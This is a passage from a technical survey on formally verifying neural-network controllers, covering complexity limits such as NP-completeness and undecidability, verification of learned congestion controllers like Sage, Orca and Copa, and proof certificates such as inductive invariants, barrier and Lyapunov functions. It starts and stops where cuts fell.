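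In *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control*, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) point out that a program can often check the behaviour of a finite-state system in time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables. They recount that Richard Bellman named this growth in difficulty the *curse of dimensionality*.

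The more a verifier relies on a grid, theSharper its computation grows with the number of state variables. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) covers both Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and methods that push sets forward. The standard form of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability stores a value at every point of a grid, so its storage grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A box in 12 dimensions takes only 24 numbers to describe, so a tool that pushes boxes forward has this exponential growth only when it starts splitting them. Even then, it can't split them very finely. CROWN-Reach uses 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor, fewer than the 4,096 it would need to halve the range of each variable once.

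Controllers for computer networks often have more state variables than these vehicles do. Aurora has 30 inputs, and all of them belong to the state because its next decision depends on them. Sage has more than twice as many inputs.

A longer horizon also adds variables, because outside conditions can change at every step. If bandwidth can take ten values at each of 50 steps, there are 10^50 scenarios, even for a system with a single state variable.

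### What no exact method can avoid

Better shapes and well-chosen splits can reduce all of this growth. Complexity theory is about what any algorithm could achieve, however clever.

One verification problem is to decide whether a given network has an input, within given limits, that breaks a given property. Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in *polynomial time*, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

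Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause might be "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The result is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network adds up the results for all clauses, so the property "the sum is always below the number of clauses" fails exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A few more neurons prevent inputs between 0 and 1 from violating the property when the puzzle has no solution.

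Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues. For example, Katz and colleagues used the offending input as evidence but didn't show that it can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off setting of every neuron. Fixing these settings leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. They also showed that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

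These results are about finding a violation. Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that the complementary problem, proving that no violation exists, is *co-NP-complete*. A polynomial-time algorithm for either problem would also solve the other.

If the rest of the system is also piecewise linear, a closed-loop run of T steps is equivalent to one network containing T copies of the controller, so the problem gets larger but stays in the same class. Repetition can still make a very small system hard to verify. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) proved in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* that, for systems whose next state is a continuous piecewise-linear function of the current one, deciding whether the system reaches a target region within T steps is NP-complete even with two state variables.

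Verification can be hard even with few state variables, because a single variable can hold many choices in its digits. The Subset Sum puzzle, in which the goal is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total, can be encoded this way. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7 and 9 and the total is 13. One state variable stores the choices as digits, with 4 for "take" and 1 for "leave", so 0.414 means taking the 4 and the 9. At each step, the system removes the leading digit and, if it is a 4, adds the corresponding number to a running total in a second variable. Starting from 0.414, the running total is 13 after three steps. To find out whether any starting state reaches 13, a verifier has to solve the puzzle.

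The problem becomes harder still when unknown quantities multiply each other. In an ordinary query, the unknown inputs are multiplied only by fixed weights. Wurm studied queries in which the weights are also uncertain, for instance because of memory faults. Finding a violation is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. This holds even if the network has no ReLUs. Wurm's theorem concerns the network's weights, but the toy player has a similar product, because download time multiplied by bandwidth equals the bitrate. If the bandwidth could take any value between 1 and 3, a linear encoding would no longer be exact.

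### Runs without a time limit

Without a fixed horizon, the problem can be *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm always stops with the right answer. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this for ReLU controllers with only three inputs and three outputs. In the proof, the controlled system only sets the next state to the network's output.

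The three state variables are the line number of a simple program and the values of two counters. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. One pass through the network carries out one instruction. Such programs can perform any computation, given enough time, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever reaches its last line. So no algorithm can decide for every such controller whether the system ever reaches the corresponding states.

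The difficulty predates neural controllers. Blondel and Tsitsiklis describe a fixed system, given by a matrix of about 1,000 by 1,000 whole numbers, whose state variables are each limited to between 0 and 1. No algorithm can tell for every starting state whether this system eventually reaches zero. Stability, which requires every run to settle at a rest point, is also undecidable for linear systems under ReLU controllers, according to *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021). *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) extends this result to model-predictive control, which finds each action by solving a small optimisation problem.

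Some of these constructions need counters that can grow without bound or numbers with unlimited digits, which real computers don't have. Bazille and colleagues studied systems that round every state to a fixed number of binary digits. The number of possible states is then finite, so the problem becomes decidable even without a time limit. But it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory, including every problem in NP.

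A time limit doesn't always make the verification problem decidable. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that the problem is undecidable for any type of controller if the equations of motion are nonlinear, and therefore computes over-approximations.

Some individual cases can be decided even though the general problem is undecidable. If a piecewise-linear system can violate a property, a verifier that checks runs of one step, then two, then three will eventually find a violation. If the system is safe, this search never ends, but another method may still prove that the property holds, as k-induction did for Aurora.

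### Does random noise make networks easier to verify?

The networks in these proofs are artificial, and their weights fit together exactly. One might hope that a little randomness in the weights would destroy this structure and make verification easy. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, is a precedent. It can be very slow on specially constructed problems but is fast on average after small random changes to their numbers.

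Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that adding random noise to a network's parameters does not, in general, make exact verification easy. In the paper's model, an adversary chooses a network, and random noise then changes every weight and bias independently. The weights lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1/2048. If a verifier always gave the right answer, and its average running time over the noise was polynomial for every network the adversary might choose, then randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most researchers think this is impossible.

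The proof uses 3-SAT puzzles that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied, whatever values the variables take. Telling these two kinds apart is also NP-hard. For a puzzle with 600 clauses, Soltanalian's network has about 2,400 ReLUs. Its largest output is 200 if the puzzle has a solution and at most 180 if it doesn't, so checking whether the output can exceed 190 tells the two kinds apart. The noise would have to shift the largest output by at least 10 to change the answer, which has a probability below 10^−32. The gap between the two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses, so larger networks don't become more sensitive to the noise.

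Soltanalian's theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every network an adversary could choose, but Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Exact verification is NP-complete, so it has a polynomial-time algorithm only if every problem in NP has one. Whether they all do is the P versus NP question, which is still open. NP-completeness therefore doesn't prove that exact verification takes exponential time, although this is often claimed.

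Exponential lower bounds usually rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Because 3-SAT instances can be translated into networks of proportional size, ETH implies that exact verification takes time exponential in the number of neurons, at least for some networks.

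In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time of roughly

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

As n grows, log log n / √(log n) approaches zero, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any positive c. Lower bounds that assumed ETH are therefore no longer proven. Some may still be true, but they need new proofs. Verification is still NP-complete, because that proof only translates one problem into another. The undecidability results and Soltanalian's theorem don't depend on ETH either.

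The algorithm doesn't automatically speed up other problems in NP. For example, Fortnow notes that it doesn't help with Subset Sum, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a neural network's arithmetic into true-or-false variables is likely to add too many as well.

For 3-SAT itself, the improvement appears only on impractically large inputs. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant factor of 1 in the exponent, the new exponent is still n/2 when n is 2^256 (about 10^77). Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the algorithm's actual parameters and found that it searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the refutation doesn't affect verifiers in practice.

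### Theorems and the limits of present tools

The NP-completeness, undecidability and Soltanalian results are worst-case theorems. They apply only to methods, present or future, that give a definite and correct answer for every controller. Reachability tools can be both sound and fast because they sometimes answer "inconclusive". But unless P equals NP, no sound polynomial-time tool can prove every true property, even for single networks.

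The wrapping effect and grid size limit only particular methods, and a tool that uses different shapes to enclose the reachable states may do better. The number of variables alone doesn't determine the difficulty either, since CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in continuous time.

The theorems also don't show how often hard cases occur. Blondel and Tsitsiklis call the emphasis on the worst case "not fully satisfactory", because an algorithm may be slow only on a small minority of problems. They add that an average case is often difficult to define precisely and reasonably. That is true of trained controllers, so the best evidence of how hard they are to verify still comes from benchmarks.

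## What can be proved when the environment has no formal model?

A proof about a congestion controller has to describe the internet path as well as the neural network. Unlike benchmark systems such as the pendulum and the quadrotor, an internet path has no equations of motion.

Suppose an operator wants to prove that Sage always uses at least half of the available bandwidth. According to Hè and colleagues, the proof would have to describe Sage's network, how Linux spaces out packets, the timing of acknowledgements, the queue at the slowest link, and changing link conditions. Acknowledgements confirm which packets have arrived and prompt the sender to transmit more. These parts affect one another. Sage's action determines how many packets are in flight, these packets fill the queue, a full queue delays and drops packets, and the delays and losses become Sage's next inputs. The proof would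 have to follow this loop for hundreds of round trips, each lasting from when a packet is sent to when its acknowledgement arrives.

Hè and colleagues call formal verification of the closed loop intractable in practice. They base this on the system's complexity rather than on a failed proof attempt, arguing that some parts of the loop have no precise model and others have one that is too large to solve.

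| Part of the loop | Existing description | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sage's neural network | Its weights define it exactly | Size, and the memory it keeps between steps |
| Queue at the slowest link | A few lines of arithmetic | The number of packets |
| Linux pacing and acknowledgements | Source code, but not the timing on a particular machine | Translation into logic, and size |
| Bandwidth, delay and loss on the link | Nothing that predicts them | Deciding which changes are feasible |
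| Other senders on the same link | Nothing for an unknown mix of senders | They react to Sage's packets |

The size of the problem makes verification difficult. Sage makes a decision every 10 milliseconds, so a 50-second run contains 5,000 decisions, ten times as many as in the CartPole benchmark that most tools struggled with. At 100 Mbit/s, the sender can transmit more than 400,000 full-size packets in that time.

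A worst-case proof is possible without a model that predicts the link's bandwidth. The proof only has to cover every bandwidth sequence that counts as feasible, though someone still has to decide which sequences those are.

The argument is weaker for Pensieve and Park. Both controllers were trained in simulators, which are programs with explicit rules that an engineer could translate into logic, although size is the main obstacle to doing so.

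In an earlier version of the paper, Hè and colleagues also say that any approximation of Sage's environment might hide the true worst case. This is true only if the approximation leaves out some of the environment's behaviour. If it keeps all of the real behaviour and adds more, its worst case is at least as bad as the real one, and may be much worse.

### A small model of many paths

Arun, Arashloo and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior*, built a model of this kind. Their tool, CCAC, replaces the whole path with one queue followed by a fixed delay. The queue has a link rate C and a jitter limit D. It may send packets as soon as the link rate allows, or hold them back for up to D seconds and release them in a burst. As long as enough packets are waiting, the total amount S(t) that has left the queue by time t satisfies

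C·(t − D) ≤ S(t) ≤ C·t.

If the link carries 1,000 packets a second and D is 40 milliseconds, between 960 and 1,000 packets have left after one second. The model assigns no probabilities to these outcomes. CCAC encodes the path and the controller as one formula for the whole run, and a solver searches for a sequence of permitted behaviours that breaks the property.

Arun and colleagues proved that this queue can reproduce the behavior of any constant-rate link followed by arbitrary delays of up to D, provided the packets stay in order. It can also reproduce the behavior of rate limiters that let short bursts through. With unlimited buffers, a single queue can reproduce any behavior of two such queues in a row, if its link rate is the lower of their two rates and its jitter limit is the sum of theirs. The model therefore covers many network paths that nobody has described individually.

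To keep the formula small, CCAC divides each round trip into only one to three time steps. Arun and colleagues loosened the rules so that this coarse version still allows everything the continuous model allows. As with any over-approximation, a property proved for the coarse version also holds in the continuous model, but a violation may not be real, so they checked the violations by hand.

They also excluded paths on which no controller could do well. If the link rate could change arbitrarily, for example, there would be nothing useful to prove. Regret accounts for such paths without excluding them.

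CCAC found a surprising failure in a textbook algorithm that increases the amount of data in flight gradually and halves its limit after a loss. Let one unit be the amount of data that fills the path without queuing, and suppose the buffer holds two units and jitter can double the round-trip time:

1. The path adds the maximum delay, and the sender's limit grows to four units before a packet is lost. The sender halves the limit to two.
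2. The path delivers packets evenly until only two units are in flight. It then pauses, drops one unit and delivers the other in a burst.
3. The sender counts these losses as part of the earlier event and doesn't halve its limit again. With nothing left in flight, it sends two units at once.
4. This burst overflows the buffer, and the sender halves its limit to one unit. Because the round trip takes twice as long as it would without jitter, the sender uses only half of the link.

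Copa, a controller that responds to delay, shows how much a proof can depend on the path model. With a single source of jitter, a maximum jitter of one round trip and an unlimited buffer, CCAC proved that Copa eventually always uses at least 50% of the link. With several sources of jitter in a row, its throughput can fall almost to zero. Copa slows down when its delay measurements never indicate an empty queue. A single jittery device must sometimes empty its queue, but several devices can do so at different times, so the total queueing delay may never fall to zero. Two of CCAC's developers had also designed Copa and hadn't considered this case.

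These proofs cover a simplified version of each algorithm, rather than its code, with one sender on a link whose average rate is constant. The solver could reliably handle runs of up to about 20 steps, often within minutes on a laptop. Arun and colleagues extended some results to longer runs and changing link rates, but had to do part of that work by hand. *Towards provably performant congestion control* (Agarwal, Arun and colleagues, 2024) later used similar reasoning to design algorithms that provably perform well on difficult paths.

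None of the three algorithms that Arun and colleagues analysed is a neural network. Adding Sage to CCAC would require a copy of Sage's network for every decision step. Some of Sage's inputs are also ratios of measured quantities, which CCAC's linear formulas can only approximate.

### Proofs about single decisions

In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) avoid modelling the network path by proving properties of one decision at a time. Their system, later renamed Canopy, builds on Orca, a learned controller that corrects a conventional one called Cubic. Cubic computes a window W, the maximum amount of data in flight. Orca's neural network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and the sender uses the window 2^(2a)·W, so the neural network can shrink or enlarge Cubic's window by up to a factor of four.

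One of Canopy's properties concerns the queuing delay, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If all recent delays are between 0.75 and 1, the window must not grow. A simple made-up controller shows how the certificate works. It uses the last two delays, x₁ and x₂, and outputs

a = 0.5 − 0.4x₁ − 0.4x₂.

Each of the two delays is within 0.125 of the midpoint 0.875. When both are 0.875, a is −0.2. Each delay can shift a by at most 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05, so a lies between −0.3 and −0.1.

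Suppose the previous window was 100 packets and Cubic now proposes 110. The new window lies between 110 × 2^(−0.6) ≈ 73 and 110 × 2^(−0.2) ≈ 96 packets. It never exceeds 100, which proves the property for every pair of delays in the range. If Cubic proposes 120 instead, the interval runs from 79 to 104, and the proof fails. During training, Canopy still gives partial credit for the share of the interval within the limit, here about 82%, so that the training algorithm has a measure of how close the controller is to satisfying the property.

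Orca's real network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and Canopy repeats the calculation layer by layer. The intervals tend to become too wide, so Canopy divides the range of delays into 5 slices during training and 50 during evaluation, and checks each slice separately.

Yang and colleagues tested the result on 18 synthetic and 4 recorded bandwidth traces. For the high-delay property, all 50 slices passed in 50–66% of decisions, 2.2 to 3.6 times as often as for the original Orca. For the opposite property, that the window must not shrink when delays are low, all slices passed in 62–71% of decisions. They trained another version for robustness, requiring that a 5% error in the measured delay change the window by at most 1%. All slices passed in 44–70% of this version's decisions, compared with fewer than 5% of Orca's.

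Even after training for a property, Canopy often couldn't certify a third or more of its decisions, though some of those decisions may still satisfy the property.

A successful certificate is also narrow, because only the delays vary while throughput, loss and the other inputs stay at the values measured at that moment. Some of the combinations it covers may be physically impossible, since different delays would usually come with different throughput.

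The certificates don't bound throughput over a run either; performance was only measured in emulation tests. Canopy's 95th-percentile delay was 29–78% lower than Orca's when buffers were large, but it used 7.5% less bandwidth on highly variable links. Yang and colleagues note that proving properties of sequences of actions would require a model of the environment, and that such a model generally needs strong assumptions.

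### A problem without feedback

In *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) study problems in which decisions don't affect later inputs. Their tool, MetaOpt, looks for inputs on which a heuristic (a fast but imperfect method) does much worse than the optimum.

One heuristic, which Microsoft uses to route traffic between its sites, sends every small demand along its shortest path and then optimises the rest. Suppose there are two large demands of 100 units each, one from site 1 to site 2 and one from site 2 to site 3, and a small demand of 50 units from site 1 to site 3. The links 1–2 and 2–3 can each carry 100 units. The heuristic sends the small demand through site 2, which leaves room for only 50 units of each large demand, so it delivers 150 units in total. The optimal plan sends the small demand along a longer, unused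 route and delivers all 250.

To find such cases automatically, MetaOpt searches for the input I that maximises

OPT(I) − H(I),

where OPT(I) is the best possible result and H(I) is the heuristic's result. This is a two-level problem because each of these results can itself come from an optimisation. Standard solvers accept only one level.

To represent the optimal plan, MetaOpt only has to add the rules for a valid plan, because maximising the gap also maximises OPT(I). Adding only the heuristic's rules would not be enough, because the solver could then enlarge the gap by choosing a worse plan than the heuristic would produce. MetaOpt therefore replaces that optimisation with conditions that only the heuristic's best plan satisfies.

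A rectangle illustrates this step. Suppose the inner problem is to choose a width w and a length ℓ that minimise w² + ℓ², with a perimeter of at least P. The following conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, pick out the best rectangle without asking the solver to minimise anything:

- 2w = λ and 2ℓ = λ
- w + ℓ ≥ P/2 and λ ≥ 0
- λ·(w + ℓ − P/2) = 0

For P = 20, λ can't be zero, because both sides of the rectangle would then have zero length. The last condition therefore requires w + ℓ = 10, and the first makes the sides equal, so both are 5. In the full problem, P is part of the input that the outer level chooses, and these conditions become ordinary constraints.

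The last condition multiplies unknown quantities, which slows solvers down. MetaOpt can use a different set of conditions and restrict inputs such as P to a few preselected values, which removes the products. It also splits large networks into clusters and searches them separately. Both shortcuts can miss the worst input, but any gap they find is still a lower bound on the worst-case gap. On a 197-node network, MetaOpt found demands for which Microsoft's heuristic fell short of the optimum by 33.9% of the network's total capacity.

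On small problems, an exact formulation can also rule out larger gaps. For bin packing, MetaOpt proved that a common heuristic needs at most 8 bins when the optimum is 6, given the limits on the items.

Some of MetaOpt's problems involve time, such as its analysis of a packet scheduler that updates its queues after every packet, but the scheduler's decisions didn't influence which packets arrived next. Sage's decisions would, so the formula would also need rules for how the path responds.

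Translating a heuristic into mathematics is hard even without feedback. *Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization* (Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as time-consuming and error-prone, and introduces MetaEase, a tool that analyses the heuristic's source code instead. The paper reports that MetaEase matched or exceeded MetaOpt in most cases across eight heuristics. Analysing source code removes the need for a handwritten model of the heuristic, but it doesn't provide a model of an internet path.

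### From the model to the real network

A proof holds for the model used in the proof, and a scenario found by search, as with ReGuard, for the simulator or emulator that ran it. Either can fail to carry over to the real system, for different reasons.

A proof carries over to the real system if the model includes everything that system can do. Engineers can't fully confirm this by testing, because the system may still behave in a way they haven't seen. The two results for Copa show the effect of one omission. The 50% guarantee holds for a path with a single source of jitter, so an operator whose packets cross several sources can't rely on it.

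A bad scenario found in simulation carries over if the real system can reproduce just that one case. An engineer can try to recreate it on real equipment, but this may fail if the simulator left out something important. Pensieve's simulator, for instance, ignores that connections slow down after sitting idle.

Hè and colleagues avoid some of these problems for Sage by running the actual Linux networking code in an extended version of Mahimahi, a network emulator, so they don't have to model pacing or acknowledgement timing. Sage and each conventional controller run in separate copies of the emulator, which change their link settings at the same moments. If the copies fall out of step, the framework discards the result.

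The link is still artificial. The emulator sets its bandwidth, delay and loss, while a real path may also include rate limiters, competing traffic and Wi-Fi devices that send packets in groups. Arun and colleagues argue that simulations and small tests give little confidence about the wide variety of real paths. A failure found in emulation shows that Sage's code can fail under those link settings, but operators still have to find out whether their network can produce those conditions.

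### Has AI made models cheaper?

Formal verification has traditionally taken a lot of expert work. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification much cheaper and considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If a model writes nonsense, a small, reliable proof checker rejects it, and the model can generate another proof.

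That safeguard covers the proof but not the model of the environment that the proof assumes. For a software library, the code itself defines most of what the proof has to describe. Similar methods might help translate Linux's pacing code into logic, but they wouldn't show how a mobile link behaves or what other senders will do. A proof checker would accept a correct proof even if the network path it assumes were badly chosen.

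In *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, Hè and Apostolaki (2026) address the lack of a formal model by building one and testing it against observations. In their system, TypoNet, an AI agent translates records of a network's devices and connections into logical rules. A second component looks for evidence that contradicts each rule, and the agent revises the rule until the component finds none. A conventional solver then uses the rules to answer questions, such as which destinations would become unreachable if a link failed.

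TypoNet produced 128 rules for an emulated network of 515 devices in three hours, for $18.60. AI wrote 121, and people supplied the other seven. The rules agreed with 97.4% of the observations held back for testing, compared with 41% when Hè and Apostolaki turned off the search for contradictions. They reused 118 of the rules unchanged on a network more than twice as large.

The remaining 2.6% matters for a proof because if a rule is wrong or missing, the solver's answer about the network may be wrong even though it follows correctly from the rules. Hè and Apostolaki also warn that a production network can change within hours, and that a proof based on an outdated model may certify a property that no longer holds.

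TypoNet mostly describes where packets can go, not how quickly they arrive. Hè and Apostolaki leave congestion measurements to future work, so the rules don't cover the queues and delays that determine Sage's throughput. Even if an accurate model of those took little compute, size would still be a problem, because the formula for a 50-second run would contain 5,000 copies of Sage's network.

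## Can a proof avoid following every step in time?

Hè and colleagues call closed-loop verification intractable in practice, partly because a proof would have to follow Sage through hundreds of round trips. But a proof doesn't always have to follow a run step by step. If a set of states contains every starting state, and no single step leads out of it, then no run leaves the set, however long it lasts. The verifier only has to check one step, although it must do so from every state in the set.

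The toy video player is small enough to check by hand. It first picks the low bitrate, as if it had just measured 1 Mbit/s, so it starts with a buffer of B = 1 and a last measured bandwidth of m = 1. From there it can only ever be in two states, which the table calls "low" and "high":

| State before the chunk | Bandwidth | Stall | Reward | State after the chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (B = 1, m = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | Low |
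| Low (B = 1, m = 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 | High |
| High (B = 5/3, m = 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 | High |
| High (B = 5/3, m = 3) | 1 | 4/3 | −7/3 | Low |

These four rows prove that no stall lasts longer than 4/3 seconds, however long the video is. The earlier formula for the whole run covered only three chunks.

### Invariants, barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

The two states form an *inductive invariant*, which is a set S that meets three conditions:

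- S contains every starting state.
- S contains no unsafe state.
- From every state in S, under every permitted outside condition, the next state is also in S.

Most systems have infinitely many states, so nobody can list them in a table. Suppose the state is a number x that starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and that any x beyond −1 or 1 is unsafe. At each step the controller halves x, and the environment adds a disturbance w between −0.4 and 0.4:

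x′ = x/2 + w.

The interval from −0.8 to 0.8 is an inductive invariant, because |x′| ≤ 0.8/2 + 0.4 = 0.8 for every x in it. This one calculation covers every sequence of disturbances, including infinite ones.

A *barrier function* h describes such a set by a formula. It is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and wherever h(x) ≥ 0 it satisfies

h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x), for some α between 0 and 1.

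The value of h may shrink, but it can't become negative. In the example, h(x) = 0.8 − |x| works with α = ½, because h(x′) ≥ 0.8 − |x|/2 − 0.4 = h(x)/2.

A *Lyapunov function* V shows that a system settles down. It is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else, and at each step it shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ:

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x).

Without the disturbance, V(x) = |x| satisfies this with κ = ½, so x approaches zero. The disturbance may keep x from ever settling, but V still limits how far x can get from zero. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that if the disturbance adds at most ν to V per step, the states with V ≤ ρ form an invariant whenever ν/κ ≤ ρ. Here ν/κ = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, the same limit as before.

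### Looking back k steps

The set of all safe states often isn't an invariant itself, because some safe states lead to unsafe ones. *k-induction* allows for this by looking at several steps at once. It proves safety if two conditions hold:

- No run is in an unsafe state at any of its first k states.
- No sequence of k safe states, starting anywhere, leads to an unsafe state at the next step.

If a run became unsafe, its first unsafe state would either be among the first k states or follow k safe ones, and the two conditions rule out both cases. For a property such as "Aurora eventually raises its rate", it is enough to show that Aurora raises its rate at least once in every k consecutive decisions.

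whiRL 2.0, a tool by Amir and colleagues, alternates between two searches. One looks for a violation within k steps of a starting state, and the other looks for a bad sequence that may start in any state. If the first finds nothing and the second finds a sequence, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach the state where that sequence starts. The tool then increases k.

Increasing k doesn't always help. Suppose we want to prove that the toy player never stalls for more than 1.5 seconds, which is true. The state B = 1 and m = 3, which no run reaches, again blocks the proof. The player stays in this state without stalling while the bandwidth is high, then stalls for 2 seconds when it drops. A bad step can therefore follow k good ones for any k, so the second condition always fails. A verifier could solve this by excluding sequences that repeat a state, or by first proving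 that B is at least 5/3 whenever m = 3, which rules out the problem state.

Finding useful facts of this kind is the hard part, and Amir and colleagues note that it is undecidable in general. Their search is semi-automatic: an engineer chooses the form of the statement, and the tool finds the tightest bound by binary search. For example, Aurora sometimes wrongly lowers its rate under excellent conditions. Within seconds, the tool found a limit on how much Aurora can lower it in one decision.

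### Random disturbances

Some systems have no useful invariant because a long run of bad luck could take them to any state. Suppose a backlog of work doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 at each step, and a backlog of 100 or more is unsafe. Enough doublings in a row always reach 100, so we can prove at most that reaching 100 is unlikely.

A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Let V be a supermartingale that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. To see why, suppose each run stops when it becomes unsafe. The average of V over all runs starts at V(x₀) and can't rise, and V is at least 1 on every stopped run, so the fraction of runs that have stopped can't exceed V(x₀).

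For the backlog x, the expected next value is 2x/3 + x/6·2 = x, so V(x) = x/100 meets the conditions. If the backlog starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This proof requires knowing the probabilities of the disturbances, whereas the invariant for x/2 + w needed only their range.

### Checking a certificate that a network has learned

Invariants, barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and supermartingales are all *certificates*. For neural controllers, engineers often train a second network to serve as the certificate V. Training tests V only on sample states, so a verifier must then prove that the conditions hold everywhere.

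Li and colleagues explain how to do this with α,β-CROWN, a verifier for neural networks. They combine the controller π, the rule f for the next state and the certificate V into one function:

F(x) = (1 − κ)·V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))).

V shrinks fast enough wherever F is at least zero. F contains one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, however long the run is. Any disturbances add inputs for only a single step. With 12 state variables and 12 disturbances per step, the verifier handles 24 inputs, instead of the 612 coefficients in the earlier 50-step bound.

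One complication is that α,β-CROWN checks boxes, while the states with V(x) < ρ usually form a curved region. Requiring F ≥ 0 throughout a surrounding box would often fail even for a valid certificate, because V needs to shrink only inside the region. The verifier therefore checks that every x in the box meets at least one of these conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the region.
- F(x) ≥ 0, and the next state is still in the box.

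From any state in the region, the next state is in the box and has a lower V, so it is in the region too.

The tool first uses gradients to search for a state that breaks the condition. If it finds none, it uses linear relaxations and branch-and-bound, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

The rest point needs special treatment because V is zero there both before and after the step, which leaves no room for loose bounds. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance or leave out a small region around the point. In their continuous-time version, the proof then shows that every run enters the small region and stays there, but not that it converges to the exact rest point.

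### Docking a spacecraft

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) used certificates on a docking task like the one the reachability tools haven't solved. The spacecraft, again with four state variables, must reach another spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit.

Their certificate covers both requirements. For fixed numbers β < α and ε > 0, it satisfies:

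- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, V falls by at least ε in one step.

V starts at β or below and falls by at least ε at each step until the spacecraft docks, so it never reaches α. V also has a lowest possible value, so the spacecraft must eventually dock. With the ε of 10⁻⁷ that Mandal and colleagues used, V could take ten million steps to fall by 1. In simulation, though, the spacecraft docked after about 50 to 60 steps on average with the larger networks they tried.

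They trained the controller and the certificate together. Whenever the verifier found a state that violated a condition, they added nearby states to the training data and retrained both networks. They also set V by hand in the goal and unsafe regions, so the network had less to learn.

Each attempt had 12 hours. Without the fixed values, only one attempt succeeded, for the smallest set of starting positions. With them, two of five attempts succeeded for positions up to 3 metres from the target in each direction, and none did for 4 metres.

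Mandal and colleagues then divided the task into stages. One controller brings the spacecraft in from nearby, and each additional controller brings it from farther away into the region that the previous certificate covers. With five stages, the proof covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction. Training and verification took 5.7 hours in total, counting only the fastest attempt at each stage.

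Mandal and colleagues' proof about reinforcement-learning controllers holds for any number of steps, which suggests that long runs don't make verification hopeless. They used five controllers, each with two layers of 20 neurons, and retrained them until the proof succeeded. This doesn't solve the competition's docking benchmark, where the controller is much larger and can't be retrained because it is fixed.

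### Guaranteed returns

Certificates can also bound rewards. In the toy player, we can assign φ = 5/3 to the low state and φ = 0 to the high state. In each of the four rows of the table, the reward plus the change in φ is at least −2/3. For example, going from high to low gives −7/3 + 5/3 = −2/3. Over T chunks, the return plus the total change in φ is therefore at least −2T/3. The player starts in the low state, where φ is highest, so the total change can't be positive, and the return is at least −2T/3 in every scenario, for a video of any length.

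Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, do this for controllers whose measurements contain random noise. They train a network h that satisfies, at every state before the end of a run,

h(x) ≤ reward + expected value of h(x′).

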